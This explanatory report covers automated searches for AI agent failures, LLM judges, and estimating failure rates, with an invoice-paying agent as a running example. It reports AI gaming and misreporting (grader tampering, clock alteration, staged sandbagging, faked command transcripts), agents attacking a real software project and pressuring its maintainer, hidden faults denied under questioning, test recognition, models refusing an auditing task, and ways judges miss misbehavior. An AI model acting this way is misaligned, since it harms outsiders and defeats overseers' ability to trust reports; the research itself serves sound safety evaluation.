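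People confirmed 117 of the successful instructions, and many of these also caused harm when the team gave them to other leading agents. This lends some support to the idea behind the 2018 predictor, that one agent's failures help predict another's.

In AutoElicit, Jones, Zhang and colleagues count a run as a failure only if the agent pursued a harmful course on purpose, usually because it misunderstood what the user wanted. They deliberately exclude slips, such as clicking Delete when the agent meant to click Save. They call these general mistakes and expect better models to stop making them. A mistyped account number therefore wouldn't count as a failure, even if it sent $90,000 to a stranger.

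### What an automated search overlooks

Nobody knows how many failures a real agent has, so it is hard to tell what share of them a search finds. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *AuditBench* by planting the faults themselves. They trained 56 models to each have one hidden fault, such as flattery or a secret loyalty, and to deny it when asked. An automated investigator, separate from Petri, then questioned each model and submitted up to ten guesses about its fault.

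One of the investigator's guesses was right about 37% of the time when it used only ordinary conversation. The best additional tools, which had another model write many varied prompts, raised this rate above 50%. The investigator easily found habits that showed in nearly every reply, such as flattery. It often missed habits that appeared only in particular contexts, because they never came up in the replies it got.

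One model, for example, gave glowing feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator made no progress until it had the model write some typical user messages. Several of these began by mentioning a job at Anthropic, and when the investigator sent them back, the model responded with flattery.

The researchers trained in these conversational habits on purpose, so the percentages won't carry over to an agent that moves money. But failures that depend on a narrow context will probably still be the hardest for this kind of search to find. Those are also the failures for which a company most needs the search, since its ordinary tests will catch the rest.

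A better tool didn't always help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator would often use a productive tool five or ten times and then go back to chatting, or see the hidden habit and dismiss it as incidental.

### People and programs as testers

The largest direct comparison of human and automated testers comes from *Crucible*, a website where people try to break language models' defenses. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users at 30 challenges. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand.

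Automation had the clearest advantage where success depended on trying many variations systematically. On some challenges that needed an imaginative idea, though, people who succeeded by hand were about five times faster.

The gap of 22 percentage points probably exaggerates what automation adds. Users chose their own methods, and those who can write an attack program are likely to be more skilled. The researchers also had to infer who was using automation. As a first step, they labeled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual. Someone who gave up after three tries therefore counts as a manual failure, so some of the gap may be due to persistence.

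*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains why it is difficult to compare human testers with automated programs. Human testers range from beginners to experts, so their average performance is a poor measure of what a good tester can do. A program may make thousands of times as many attempts, so its success rate per attempt can look poor even if it finds more weaknesses per hour. A fairer comparison might give both sides the same budget and count the distinct failures each finds.

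*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) comes closer to showing how much attack methods devised by people overlap with those devised by an automated attacker. Its attacker can use either set of methods or both. It succeeded 75% of the time with the human methods, 78% with its own, and 82% with both, although the text of the paper gives 86% for the combination. By either figure, each set succeeded in some cases where the other failed, but most of their successes overlapped.

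All three works concern deliberate attacks, where the tester knows what success looks like. In a search for unsuspected accidents, the tester doesn't know this, and the failures that people and programs find may overlap less. The company can give the program a bookkeeper's ideas as seeds, such as a holiday during a change of bank, and let it combine them with the long runs in which an agent may lose an instruction.

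## Judging thousands of runs when failures are rare

If a program builds each situation for $1 and runs it for $2, the invoice company can get 10,000 transcripts for $30,000. Reading them would take 5,000 hours and cost $500,000, assuming half an hour per transcript, which is about how long the MP-Bench experts needed for one with 33 steps. One person working full time would need two and a half years, and the company would probably be using a different agent by then.

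### What people, judges and code can see

The company can leave most of the reading to a judge or to programmatic checks, but each has blind spots.

| | What it examines | What it tends to miss | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reader | The transcript, with knowledge of the job | Details buried in long transcripts | About $50 |
| Judge | The transcript, sometimes with the agent's reasoning | Harm in a run that looks successful | Grows with the transcript's length |
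| Programmatic check | Recorded actions and the final state | Anything its author didn't think of | Almost nothing once written |

A programmatic check works best when the tester planted the trap. For example, a tester who puts a thief's email in the mailbox knows the thief's account number, so a line of code can search the payments for it. VERA writes a check like this for each of its test cases.

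People can write such a check only for a harm they have already imagined. Before July 2026, Anthropic had little reason to write code that looks for false witness statements. A broader rule might flag every payment to an account that isn't in the contact list. It would catch many kinds of failure, but it would also flag every supplier who really has changed banks.

Many tasks also have more than one right answer. Lù and colleagues cite a spreadsheet whose records may appear in any order and a logo that satisfies the user without matching a reference image. A check on the final state misses careless actions that happen to end well. A judge can detect them but makes more mistakes than code does.

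### How many flags are real

Suppose a judge flags the runs it considers failures, and a person reviews the flags. The share of flags that are real depends on three numbers: the failure rate f, the detection rate d (the share of failures that the judge flags), and the false-alarm rate a. A run produces a true flag with chance f × d and a false one with chance (1 − f) × a, so

share of flags that are real = f × d / (f × d + (1 − f) × a)

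Suppose 50 of the company's 10,000 runs contain a failure, and the judge detects 98% of failures and wrongly flags 3% of harmless runs. It flags 49 of the failures and about 299 of the 9,950 harmless runs. Of the roughly 348 flagged runs, only 14% contain a failure, and reviewing them all at half an hour each takes about 174 hours.

The table applies the same judge to other failure rates.

| Failures in 10,000 runs | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real | Review time |
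|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 196 | 294 | 40% | 245 hours |
| 50 | 49 | 299 | 14% | 174 hours |
| 10 | 10 | 300 | 3% | 155 hours |
| 1 | 1 | 300 | 0.3% | 150 hours |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly all the runs are harmless in every row. The company pays for about three and a half hours of review per failure found when there are 50 failures, and for 150 hours, or $15,000, when there is only one. The reviewer then has to recognize that one failure among 300 false alarms, and may not read the next flag carefully after rejecting 200 in a row.

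Raising the judge's detection rate from 98% to 100% wouldn't help much, since it would catch only about one more failure out of 50. Halving the false-alarm rate would save about 75 hours. But for half the flags to be real when one run in 10,000 fails, the judge could wrongly flag only about one harmless run in 10,000. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low would take about 30,000 runs that somebody had verified to be harmless, with no false alarms among them.

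Failure rates in real use vary so much that the same judge can be useful in one setting and nearly useless in another. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used judges to look for coding agents that overstated their success or weakened the review of their own work without permission. The 8,600 real sessions came from a public collection and from Zhang's employer, the research group Transluce. Severe overstatement of success turned up in 1.8% of the public sessions but only 0.1% of Transluce's. A judge that catches 98% of failures and wrongly flags 3% of the other sessions would be right in about 37% of its flags at the higher rate and 3% at the lower.

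### Testing judges on labeled transcripts

To measure a judge's detection and false-alarm rates, researchers need transcripts that people have labeled. The research nonprofit METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 transcripts of agents doing software and research tasks, and people reviewed 2,690 of them. The labels mainly concern reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a better score, and sandbagging, in which it deliberately does worse than it could.

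METR's judges scored each transcript from 0 to 10. A tester then chooses the score at which a run is flagged. A lower cutoff catches more failures but causes more false alarms. METR estimated that its staff could cope with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. At that rate, the best judges caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging.

A year later, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the test with two of METR's original judges (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). It also added a second set of transcripts, of risky things agents had done for real users. Hall and Thompson call the models auditors, although the models only read transcripts. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused the task. Hall and Thompson suspect that different instructions would have prevented the refusals, but they kept METR's wording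 to keep the results comparable.

The strongest judges caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging at a 5% false-alarm rate. The news site OpenTools reports in *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* that GPT-5 detected 98% of reward hacking and that detection of sandbagging ranged from 71% to 81%. It also reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. A judge with 98% detection and a 3% false-alarm rate would produce that ratio if 2% of runs contained misbehavior. If one run in 10,000 did, the same judge would raise about 300 false alarms for each real catch.

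All the judges caught one agent that edited its grading function to give itself full marks. The agent had discovered that it shared a software library with the program grading it, and it explained the trick in its written reasoning. But judges sometimes miss cheating that is just as blatant. In METR's original test, an agent that was supposed to speed up a program altered the clock to make the program seem to take a thousandth of the time. The judge, o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0 and stated that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

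Hall and Thompson conclude that the judges they tested can't be relied on to catch nearly every case of misbehavior but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is. The estimate is the number of flagged runs minus the expected number of false alarms. If a judge flags 348 of 10,000 runs and its false-alarm rate is 3%, about 300 of the flags are false alarms and about 50 runs contain real failures. But if the false-alarm rate is really 2.5%, the estimate rises to about 100 failures, and if it is 3.5%, the estimate falls to zero. The method therefore works well for common misbehavior, but when failures are much rarer than false alarms, a small error in the false-alarm rate ruins the estimate.

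### Judges tested on staged failures

The figures for sandbagging come from staged cases. METR looked for natural examples and found none of the serious kinds, so it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage its tasks without getting caught. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, and METR had another model edit the mentions out. METR warns that this sabotage is often obvious and that real sandbagging might look just like a weaker model's work. The judges became worse at detecting sandbagging when METR hid the agents' reasoning from them, but not at detecting reward hacking, which usually shows in the code an agent writes. An agent that underperformed on purpose without writing down why could be much harder to catch than these results suggest.

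The result can depend heavily on how researchers stage the failures. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same judge missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the team had generated them. The judge would probably miss none of the invoice company's 50 failures if they were like the easiest of these attacks, but it would miss 11 or 12 if they were like the hardest.

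Training a judge on staged failures doesn't solve the problem either. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) trained a small model on 153,581 examples of known, easily constructed misbehavior. The model improved mainly at detecting similar misbehavior. It did not reliably improve at detecting the unfamiliar kinds that a search for rare failures is meant to find.

### Long runs are harder to judge

Judges do worse when the evidence is a small detail in a long run. In AgentHorizon, Lù and colleagues made the incorrect examples by swapping the instructions between two recordings of similar tasks. Each recording still shows competent, finished work, but it no longer matches the instruction. In one example, the instruction was to draw a logo with a triangle, but the person draws a pentagon, then colors and exports it without mistakes. With the instructions hidden, one model judged 98.9% of both the correct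 and the incorrect recordings successful.

The best judge, GPT-5.5 working through the coding program Codex, reached 80.9% balanced accuracy on the harder of the two main test sets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures the judge rejected and the share of correct runs it accepted. The table lists those two shares separately and shows how many runs such a judge would flag out of 10,000 if 50 were failures.

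| Judge | Failures rejected | Correct runs rejected | True flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with Codex | 90.0% | 28.2% | 45 | 2,806 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini CLI | 89.7% | 34.4% | 45 | 3,423 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code | 75.4% | 23.3% | 38 | 2,318 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, shown the whole run at once | 61.5% | 6.2% | 31 | 617 |

Reviewing GPT-5.5's flags would take over 1,400 hours. Qwen has lower balanced accuracy, 77.6%, but its flags would take less than a quarter of the time to review. A company with one reviewer might reasonably prefer Qwen, even though it misses 19 of the 50 failures.

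Most companies should expect better numbers than these, because the harder set contains the examples that three other models most often got wrong, and every failure in it is a near miss. On the easier set, the four judges' balanced accuracy was between 86% and 96%. The team also didn't measure how often independent human reviewers agreed about the examples, so some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be matters of opinion.

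Of the three types of failure, judges were worst at identifying harmful side effects, where the person completes the task but also does something damaging. This is the more worrying result for a safety team. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, approved a 195-step recording even though the person had published material that nobody asked for. An invoice agent would fail in much the same way if it paid every supplier correctly and then emailed the payment list to the wrong person.

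### What $400,000 of AI reading bought

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a hacking test. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the three investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A token is a piece of text, usually a short word or part of a longer one.

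A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, which take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even if the transcripts averaged only a million tokens, one person would have needed more than 30 working years to read them. The investigators had AI agents read them instead, using roughly $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided free. That is about $300 per transcript, although some of the computing was used to analyze more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

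The AI readers then produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators also couldn't check thoroughly. One reader left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent description, the AI's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR still thinks the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. But METR was reconstructing a known incident. A summary that plays down an agent's misconduct would do more damage in a search for unknown failures, because people might never look at the transcript again.

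### Reducing the false alarms

A second judge adds little to the computing bill if it reads only the runs that the first has flagged. Suppose it confirms 90% of the real failures and 10% of the false alarms. It would cut the invoice company's 348 flags to 74, of which 44 would be real failures and 30 false alarms. Reviewing them would take 37 hours instead of 174, but the company would miss five real failures that the first judge had flagged.

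This assumes that the second judge usually catches the first one's mistakes, which is more likely if the two are different models. In AgentHorizon, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 approved a recording in which someone had posted an update to the wrong company-wide channel, but GPT-5.5 rejected it. Claude Opus 4.7 also rejected a correct recording that GPT-5.5 accepted. But a confusing transcript may mislead both judges, and the second can be too lenient. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang used GPT-5.6 Sol to check every severe flag skeptically. METR found the same model siding with the agents it read about, so it may have dismissed some real cases.

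If there are still too many flags to read, the company can start with the most severe. Zhang's judges marked a case as severe if the misbehavior was blatant and persistent or had serious consequences, such as damage that is hard to reverse. They also marked cases that were hard to judge, which a reviewer could set aside for closer reading. But reviewers may never reach the cases at the bottom of the list, which might well have included the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

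A judge's numerical scores may not be precise enough to rank flagged runs. METR found that models rarely gave scores between the extremes of the scale, which leaves most flagged runs tied. For the invoice agent, it would be better to rank runs by the amount of money sent to an unapproved account, which code can read from the payment history.

Code can also check the final state of every run, including those the judge didn't flag. A programmer might spend a day, costing $800, writing a program that matches each payment to one unpaid invoice and one approved account. It would catch duplicate and misdirected payments even if the transcript looked convincing. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents learned to make their transcripts show commands other than the ones they had run. METR found such substitutions, all of them small experiments, in roughly 7% of the transcripts, and a judge that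 relied on the transcript could have missed them. But the check needs a reliable record of the state, so it works with a coded mock or a sandbox but not with an emulator that keeps no ledger.

### Reading runs that nobody flagged

The company can't learn from these steps how many failures its judge missed. Reviewing the flagged runs might confirm 49 real failures, but there could be 50 in total or 500. The flagged runs would look the same either way, because all the missed failures are among the 9,652 runs that the judge didn't flag. To measure the detection rate, people have to read a random sample that includes those unflagged runs.

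Checking the unflagged runs is expensive when failures are rare. Suppose the company reads 300 unflagged runs, which takes 150 hours and costs $15,000, and finds no failures. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the unflagged runs could contain a failure. That would be nearly 100 missed failures, so the judge may have caught only a third of the total. To show that it caught at least 90%, the company would have to read about 3,800 unflagged runs without finding a failure, at a cost of $190,000.

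METR's collection shows that such misses are a practical concern. It includes 8,229 transcripts that METR presumed harmless because it had neither detected nor deliberately induced any misbehavior in them. Based on the transcripts that people reviewed, METR estimates that about 6% of these, or nearly 500, are mislabeled. By comparison, it had identified fewer than 200 unprompted examples of misbehavior. Many of the missed cases may be minor, since METR also counts mild behavior such as giving up early. But METR also used other methods to find a few obvious cases of cheating that its judges had passed.

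The company can improve the sample by reading a larger share of the runs where missing a failure would do the most harm. It might read one in five of the unflagged runs in which the agent paid a new account and one in 100 of the rest. If it finds two failures in the first group and one in the second, it counts each failure in the first group as five and the one in the second as 100, and so estimates 110 missed failures. Nearly all of that estimate comes from a single transcript, so the total is very uncertain, but the company has a much better idea of how often the agent wrongly pays new accounts without being caught.

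## Checking whether a simulated failure would happen in reality

The invoice company now has 49 runs that its judge flagged and a reviewer accepted as failures. All 49 took place in a simulated office, where a language model or a short program stood in for the bank and the mail server. Before the developers retrain the agent or the company delays the release, somebody has to find out which of these failures could also happen with the real bank and real suppliers.

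### Rebuilding the situation

The most direct check is to rebuild the situation with real software in a sandbox and see whether the agent fails again. Suppose that in one flagged run the agent paid $18,000 to a thief who had written from a supplier's address. A tester could check this failure as follows:

1. Rerun the simulated situation, perhaps 100 times, and count the failures. The original run doesn't count, because the tester picked it for having failed.
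2. Set up a mail server on an isolated computer, load the same emails, and replace the emulated bank with the closest substitute available. That might be a test account at the bank or a mock built from recordings.
3. Run the agent in the rebuilt situation several times.
4. Remove the unrealistic details one at a time, with more runs after each change.
5. Write down which change, if any, made the failure disappear, and which parts of the environment were still imitations.

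The failure rate in step 1 determines how many runs step 3 needs. If the agent fails half the time in the simulation, ten clean runs in the sandbox are strong evidence that something in the simulation caused the failures, since that many clean runs would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 tries. If the agent fails one time in ten, ten clean runs would happen by chance 35% of the time, and the tester needs 29 clean runs to bring that down to 5%.

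The results might look like these invented ones. Each of the last three rows changes one detail of the rebuilt version.

| Version | Payments to the thief in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Simulated | 12 |
| Rebuilt with a real mail server and a mock bank | 11 |
| Rebuilt, with 600 ordinary emails added to the mailbox | 9 |
| Rebuilt, with a bookkeeper who answers questions | 10 |
| Rebuilt, without the word "verified" beside the new account | 0 |

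The differences between 9 and 12 could easily be luck, but the drop from 11 to 0 could not. The agent pays the thief because the contact list describes the new account as verified.

Changing one detail at a time can miss the cause of a failure when either of two details is enough to produce it. If a tight deadline or the word "verified" is enough on its own to make the agent pay, the agent will still pay when only one is removed. The tester should therefore also try a version with every doubtful detail removed.

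One detail can make this much difference in real experiments too. Li and colleagues cite a study of scheming, in which agents deceive people to pursue their own goals. Removing a single tool reduced the scheming rate from 59% to 3%. Whether the 59% matters in practice depends on whether deployed agents will have that tool.

### Caused by the simulation, or only revealed there

Suppose the emulator made up the word "verified". If the company's real contact list has no place for such a note, the simulation caused the failure, and the company can disregard the failure. But if clerks can type comments beside an account, one of them may someday write "verified" after a phone call with the thief. In that case, the simulation revealed a weakness that the agent would have in real use.

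The tester has to ask whether the real system could ever return the same text, because even an emulator's mistake can match how a real system behaves. Suppose the emulator confirms a transfer but leaves it out of the payment history, and the agent pays again. This couldn't happen at a bank that updates the history at once, but the same omission would be normal at a bank that takes a day to show transfers.

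For this reason, "pays a new account if it is marked as verified in the contact list" is a more useful record than "confirmed". The developers can see what to fix, and the company can look up how often that condition occurs.

Some failures are too dangerous to check on live systems. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI tested whether the model would attack outsiders during a hacking exercise. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), Petri simulated everything the model could reach, so nobody could be harmed. Repeating the successful attacks on the open internet would have put outsiders at risk. The most realistic safe test for failures like these is to repeat them on an isolated copy of the real software.

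### Failures that a simulation hides

This procedure only checks runs that failed in simulation, so it can't find failures that would happen in reality but not in the emulator. If the emulator refuses a duplicate payment that the real system would accept, the run looks harmless and nobody rebuilds it.

To find hidden failures, the company has to rebuild situations in which the agent seemed to behave well. At $2,000 each, rebuilding 30 would cost $60,000, and even if the agent handled all 30 correctly, its failure rate in such situations could still be as high as 10%. The company would do better to build one sandbox and write a program that copies the emails, contacts and balances from any simulated situation into it. It could then run 1,000 situations in both the simulation and the sandbox and compare the results.

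### Do more realistic tests show more failures?

Li and colleagues think that less realistic tests hide failures, and that relying on them "may produce dangerously optimistic estimates". Only five of the 40 test suites they reviewed use containers or live websites, and the more realistic suites report more unsafe behavior.

OpenAgentSafety gives agents a container with a command line, a web browser and a messaging program. Agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of its risky tasks, even when the request was harmless. In ToolEmu's emulator, the figure was 23.9%.

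These two suites differ in more than realism, and any of the differences could explain the gap. ToolEmu's 23.9% is for its safest agent, so it is probably fairest to compare it with the low end of the other suite's range. The tasks are also different, and an agent with a command line can do more damage than one with a few narrow tools. ToolEmu's results date from 2023, so the two suites tested different generations of models.

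Failure rates aren't always high in other containerized suites. Li and colleagues compared 12 models on ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to meet a performance target. Claude Opus 4.6 broke rules in 12% of runs, about half of ToolEmu's figure.

Two tests of indirect prompt injection allow a better comparison because both used these same 12 models and have the same date. Ten of the 12 resisted every attack in InjecAgent, which uses imitation tools. In AgentDojo, which Li and colleagues classify as containerized, attacks succeeded between 40% and 100% of the time.

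This fits their claim, but the attacks were different, and some results are odd. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were among the most cautious models when users asked for something harmful, yet they followed the planted instructions in AgentDojo every time. Li and colleagues consider this a real weakness, but a scoring mistake could also produce such an extreme result, so someone should rule that out first.

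The claim is still plausible, because an agent in a sparse simulation may have no way to do harm. A proper test would run the same agent in the same situations at two levels of realism. Li and colleagues also point out that nobody has checked the suites' results against records of real incidents. The invoice company's 1,000 paired runs would therefore give it better evidence about its own agent than the review does.

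### Agents that recognize a test

An agent may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is in a test. If it thinks somebody is checking its conduct, it may be more careful than usual, and the tester will underestimate its failure rate. The tester will overestimate the rate if the agent is more reckless than usual because it thinks the people and the money are imaginary.

Anthropic tried to make tests harder to recognize in the second version of Petri. An agent with unusual authority and access to secrets may well suspect a test, but removing these would remove what the test is about. Other clues can be avoided, such as contradictory replies from tools, users who behave implausibly, or an obviously planted temptation.

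Anthropic used two methods to remove avoidable clues that the scenario was simulated. The first was a realism classifier, a language model that checks what the auditor writes at each turn and triggers a rewrite of anything that looks implausible before the agent sees it. For the second, researchers rewrote the seed instructions by hand. They added specific names, places and background so that the auditor had less to invent, and they made temptations less obvious and moved them later in the run.

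They tried both methods on ten models and had three judges look for statements by the agent that it was being tested. On Claude models, the new seeds reduced such statements by a median of 21.7%, the classifier by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. If an agent had voiced suspicion in 40% of its runs, a 47.3% reduction would still leave about 21%. The judges could count only suspicion that the agents put in writing. Anthropic expects unspoken recognition to fall as well but doesn't have concrete evidence of how much.

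The changes also led several models to take fewer surprising actions on their own initiative. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the temptation was now surrounded by so much ordinary material that some agents never noticed it, which is a likelier explanation than better behavior. A company that hides the thief's email among 600 others could likewise mistake an unread email for good behavior, so it should check that the agent opened the email before counting a run as a pass.

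### Replaying the attack on a software project

The AISI incident of July 2026 is a rare chance to compare a simulation with a failure known to have happened. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to be solving a hacking exercise. It submitted malicious code to an unrelated, real software project and made fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. It also tried to plant instructions for other AI coding assistants.

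The agent had written that the maintainer was a "persona" created for the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduces the inquiry into why the agent attacked, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

The team started with the agent's summary of its work, written just before it submitted the code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person and that the agent was on the real internet. Then they let the agent continue for up to 50 turns, using a version of Petri to simulate the tools' replies. They ran 25 replays for each of nine levels of clarification.

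Claude Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays, even with all 16 clarifications. If the misleading words had caused the failure, replacing them should have ended it. When the team added a section telling the agent not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. But every replay began when the agent was about to send the code, so the results measure how hard the agent was to stop rather than how often it would start an attack.

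The team also asked the agent about its situation instead of letting it continue. When given about four clarifications, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but it kept attacking in the replays. A tester therefore can't confirm or dismiss a failure by describing the situation to an agent and asking what it would do.

The team then generated 100 new simulated exercises and gave them to eight models to find out whether the behavior was specific to one incident. This table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it didn't.

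| Model | Tried to deliver | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
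| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but Claude Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would be difficult. In one run that ended without an attack, Claude Mythos 5 had no way to send email and couldn't get past a sign-up CAPTCHA. A simulator that invents obstacles the real website lacks can hide failures. Claude Opus 4.8's score may also be too low, because it ran out of room for text before finishing 153 of its 200 runs.

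The other scores are harder to interpret because models may recognize that they are being tested. In only 2% of runs, Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility that the exercise was a test of its conduct. The newer Claude models raised it much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests.

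GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tools' replies were fabricated in 89% of its runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. It might therefore behave better on a network it believed to be real. But its attacks exceeded the limits of the exercise it had been given, whether or not that exercise was simulated.

The simulations reproduced a real kind of failure but are a poor guide to how often it happens. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of AISI's 43 real runs, or 21%. That figure includes actions less serious than delivering malicious code, yet it is much lower than the 60% in the simulations. The simulated exercises began with a summary of attempts that had already failed, which probably made the agent more likely to take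 desperate measures.

A simulated failure could still happen in reality even if the agent said that nothing was real. Claude Mythos 5 also said that a real maintainer was not real, and its reasons were bad. It often cited the project's file of instructions for Claude, but many human programmers keep such a file. Sometimes it even treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although the date was correct.

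Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when the agent says it is in a simulation. They cite an OpenAI figure that the company's models showed awareness of a simulation in 0.76% of internal use. At that rate, an agent that handles 10,000 real invoices a month would suspect that 76 of them were simulated.

### What a confirmed failure costs

The invoice company can now calculate the cost of the whole automated search. Suppose generating and running a simulated situation costs $1, and rebuilding one costs $2,000, which covers 20 hours of a programmer's time at $100 an hour, including the reruns with details removed.

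| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs | 10,000 × $1 | $10,000 |
| Reviewing flags | 348 × $50 | $17,400 |
| Rebuilding the finds | 49 × $2,000 | $98,000 |
| Total | | $125,400 |

ToolEmu's reviewers accepted 68.8% of flagged failures. If the same share of the 49 finds is confirmed, the company would have about 34 confirmed failures at roughly $3,700 each, with rebuilding making up 78% of the total cost. Manual testing found one severe failure on average for its $170,000 budget.

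Both budgets assume that one situation in 200 exposes a failure, so automation's only advantage in this comparison is a lower cost per situation. Building, running and reading a situation by hand costs $850, including the price of the tools spread across all 200.

The 68.8% is the least reliable number here because ToolEmu's reviewers judged transcripts without recreating the situations, and the emulator was a 2023 model. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

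| Change | Confirmed failures | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | $3,700 |
| A rebuild costs $500 | 34 | $1,500 |
| A rebuild costs $10,000 | 34 | $15,300 |
| Only 20% of finds survive | 10 | $12,800 |
| The agent fails in 10 of the 10,000 runs, not 50 | 7 | $6,700 |
| The agent fails in 1 of the 10,000 runs | 0 or 1 | $40,000 on average |
| The company also spends $190,000 to show that its judge catches 90% of failures | 34 | $9,400 |

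None of these changes makes automation as expensive as the manual budget. For a single change to do that, a rebuild would have to cost more than $116,000, or the share of finds that survive would have to fall below 1.5%.

A bad emulator could bring the share that low. If the agent truly fails in one of the 10,000 runs and the emulator creates 100 equally convincing false failures, the company would rebuild about 99 situations and spend roughly $230,000 for each real failure. Manual testing would be cheaper if the testers still found one severe failure per 200 situations. They might, if they knew the work well enough to choose better situations than the program does.

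Manual testing is also cheaper per failure if its yield is high enough. At the 20.9% yield of Feng and colleagues' hand-built tasks, the first manual round would find about 42 failures for $4,100 each. A second round, with the tools already paid for, would cost about $2,600 per failure. These estimates somewhat favor manual testing, because failures on copied tools may need confirming too, and many of the 42 would be less severe. Still, automation may save no money on kinds of failure that experts already know how to provoke.

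The 49 finds may also be less varied than they look. If they all come from one weakness, such as trusting the word "verified", the company has spent $125,400 to learn about it. It could have learned the same for $29,400 by sorting the finds by apparent cause and rebuilding one from each group. With 15 groups, the total would be $57,400, and about ten distinct failures would survive the check, at $5,600 each. The company would have to sort carefully, because two runs that both end with money in a thief's account can have different causes. If it grouped them together, it would rebuild at most one.

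## Estimating how often a failure will occur in use

If 34 of the invoice company's 49 finds turn out to be real, its search has produced 34 confirmed failures in 10,000 simulated runs. The company shouldn't expect 34 failures a month when the agent handles 10,000 invoices a month, because the search program picked situations that looked likely to cause trouble. The failure rate in the simulated runs, like an attack success rate, depends partly on the program.

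*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes exploring rare events, which means learning what they look like, from estimating how often they happen. The company has so far only explored the agent's failures, and it also needs to estimate how often they will happen to decide whether to release the agent.

### Weighting risky tests by how often they occur

Importance sampling is a standard statistical method for getting one. The tester runs risky situations more often than they occur in real use, then gives each result a weight that corrects for this:

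weight = frequency of the situation in real use / frequency of the situation in the test

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs.

In the earlier example, the thief's email arrives in one of every 2,000 tasks and the agent pays one time in 50, so the failure rate is one in 100,000. Suppose the tester knows how often the email arrives but not how often the agent pays. The tester puts the email in half of 1,000 runs, and the agent pays in about 10 of those 500. Since the email is 1,000 times as common in the test as in real use, each payment has a weight of 0.001. The ten weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 runs gives 0.00001, or one in 100,000.

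Ten failures give only a rough estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 100,000. But a tester who draws tasks at random would need about a million runs to get an equally precise estimate. At $2 a run, that would cost $2 million instead of $2,000.

The other 500 runs contain ordinary tasks, which make up nearly all of real use but only half of the test, so a failure in one of them has a weight of about 2. If the agent garbled a single account number in one of these runs, the estimate for all failures together would jump from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 500. The method therefore gives a good estimate for the failure that the tester concentrated on but a poor one for other failures.

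### When the assumed frequency is wrong

We can't tell from the runs whether the thief's email arrives once in 2,000 tasks. The table shows what the same ten failures would imply if the email arrived at other rates, for a company that handles 120,000 tasks a year and loses $50,000 on each payment to the thief.

| The email arrives once in | Correct weight | Failure rate | Expected loss per year |
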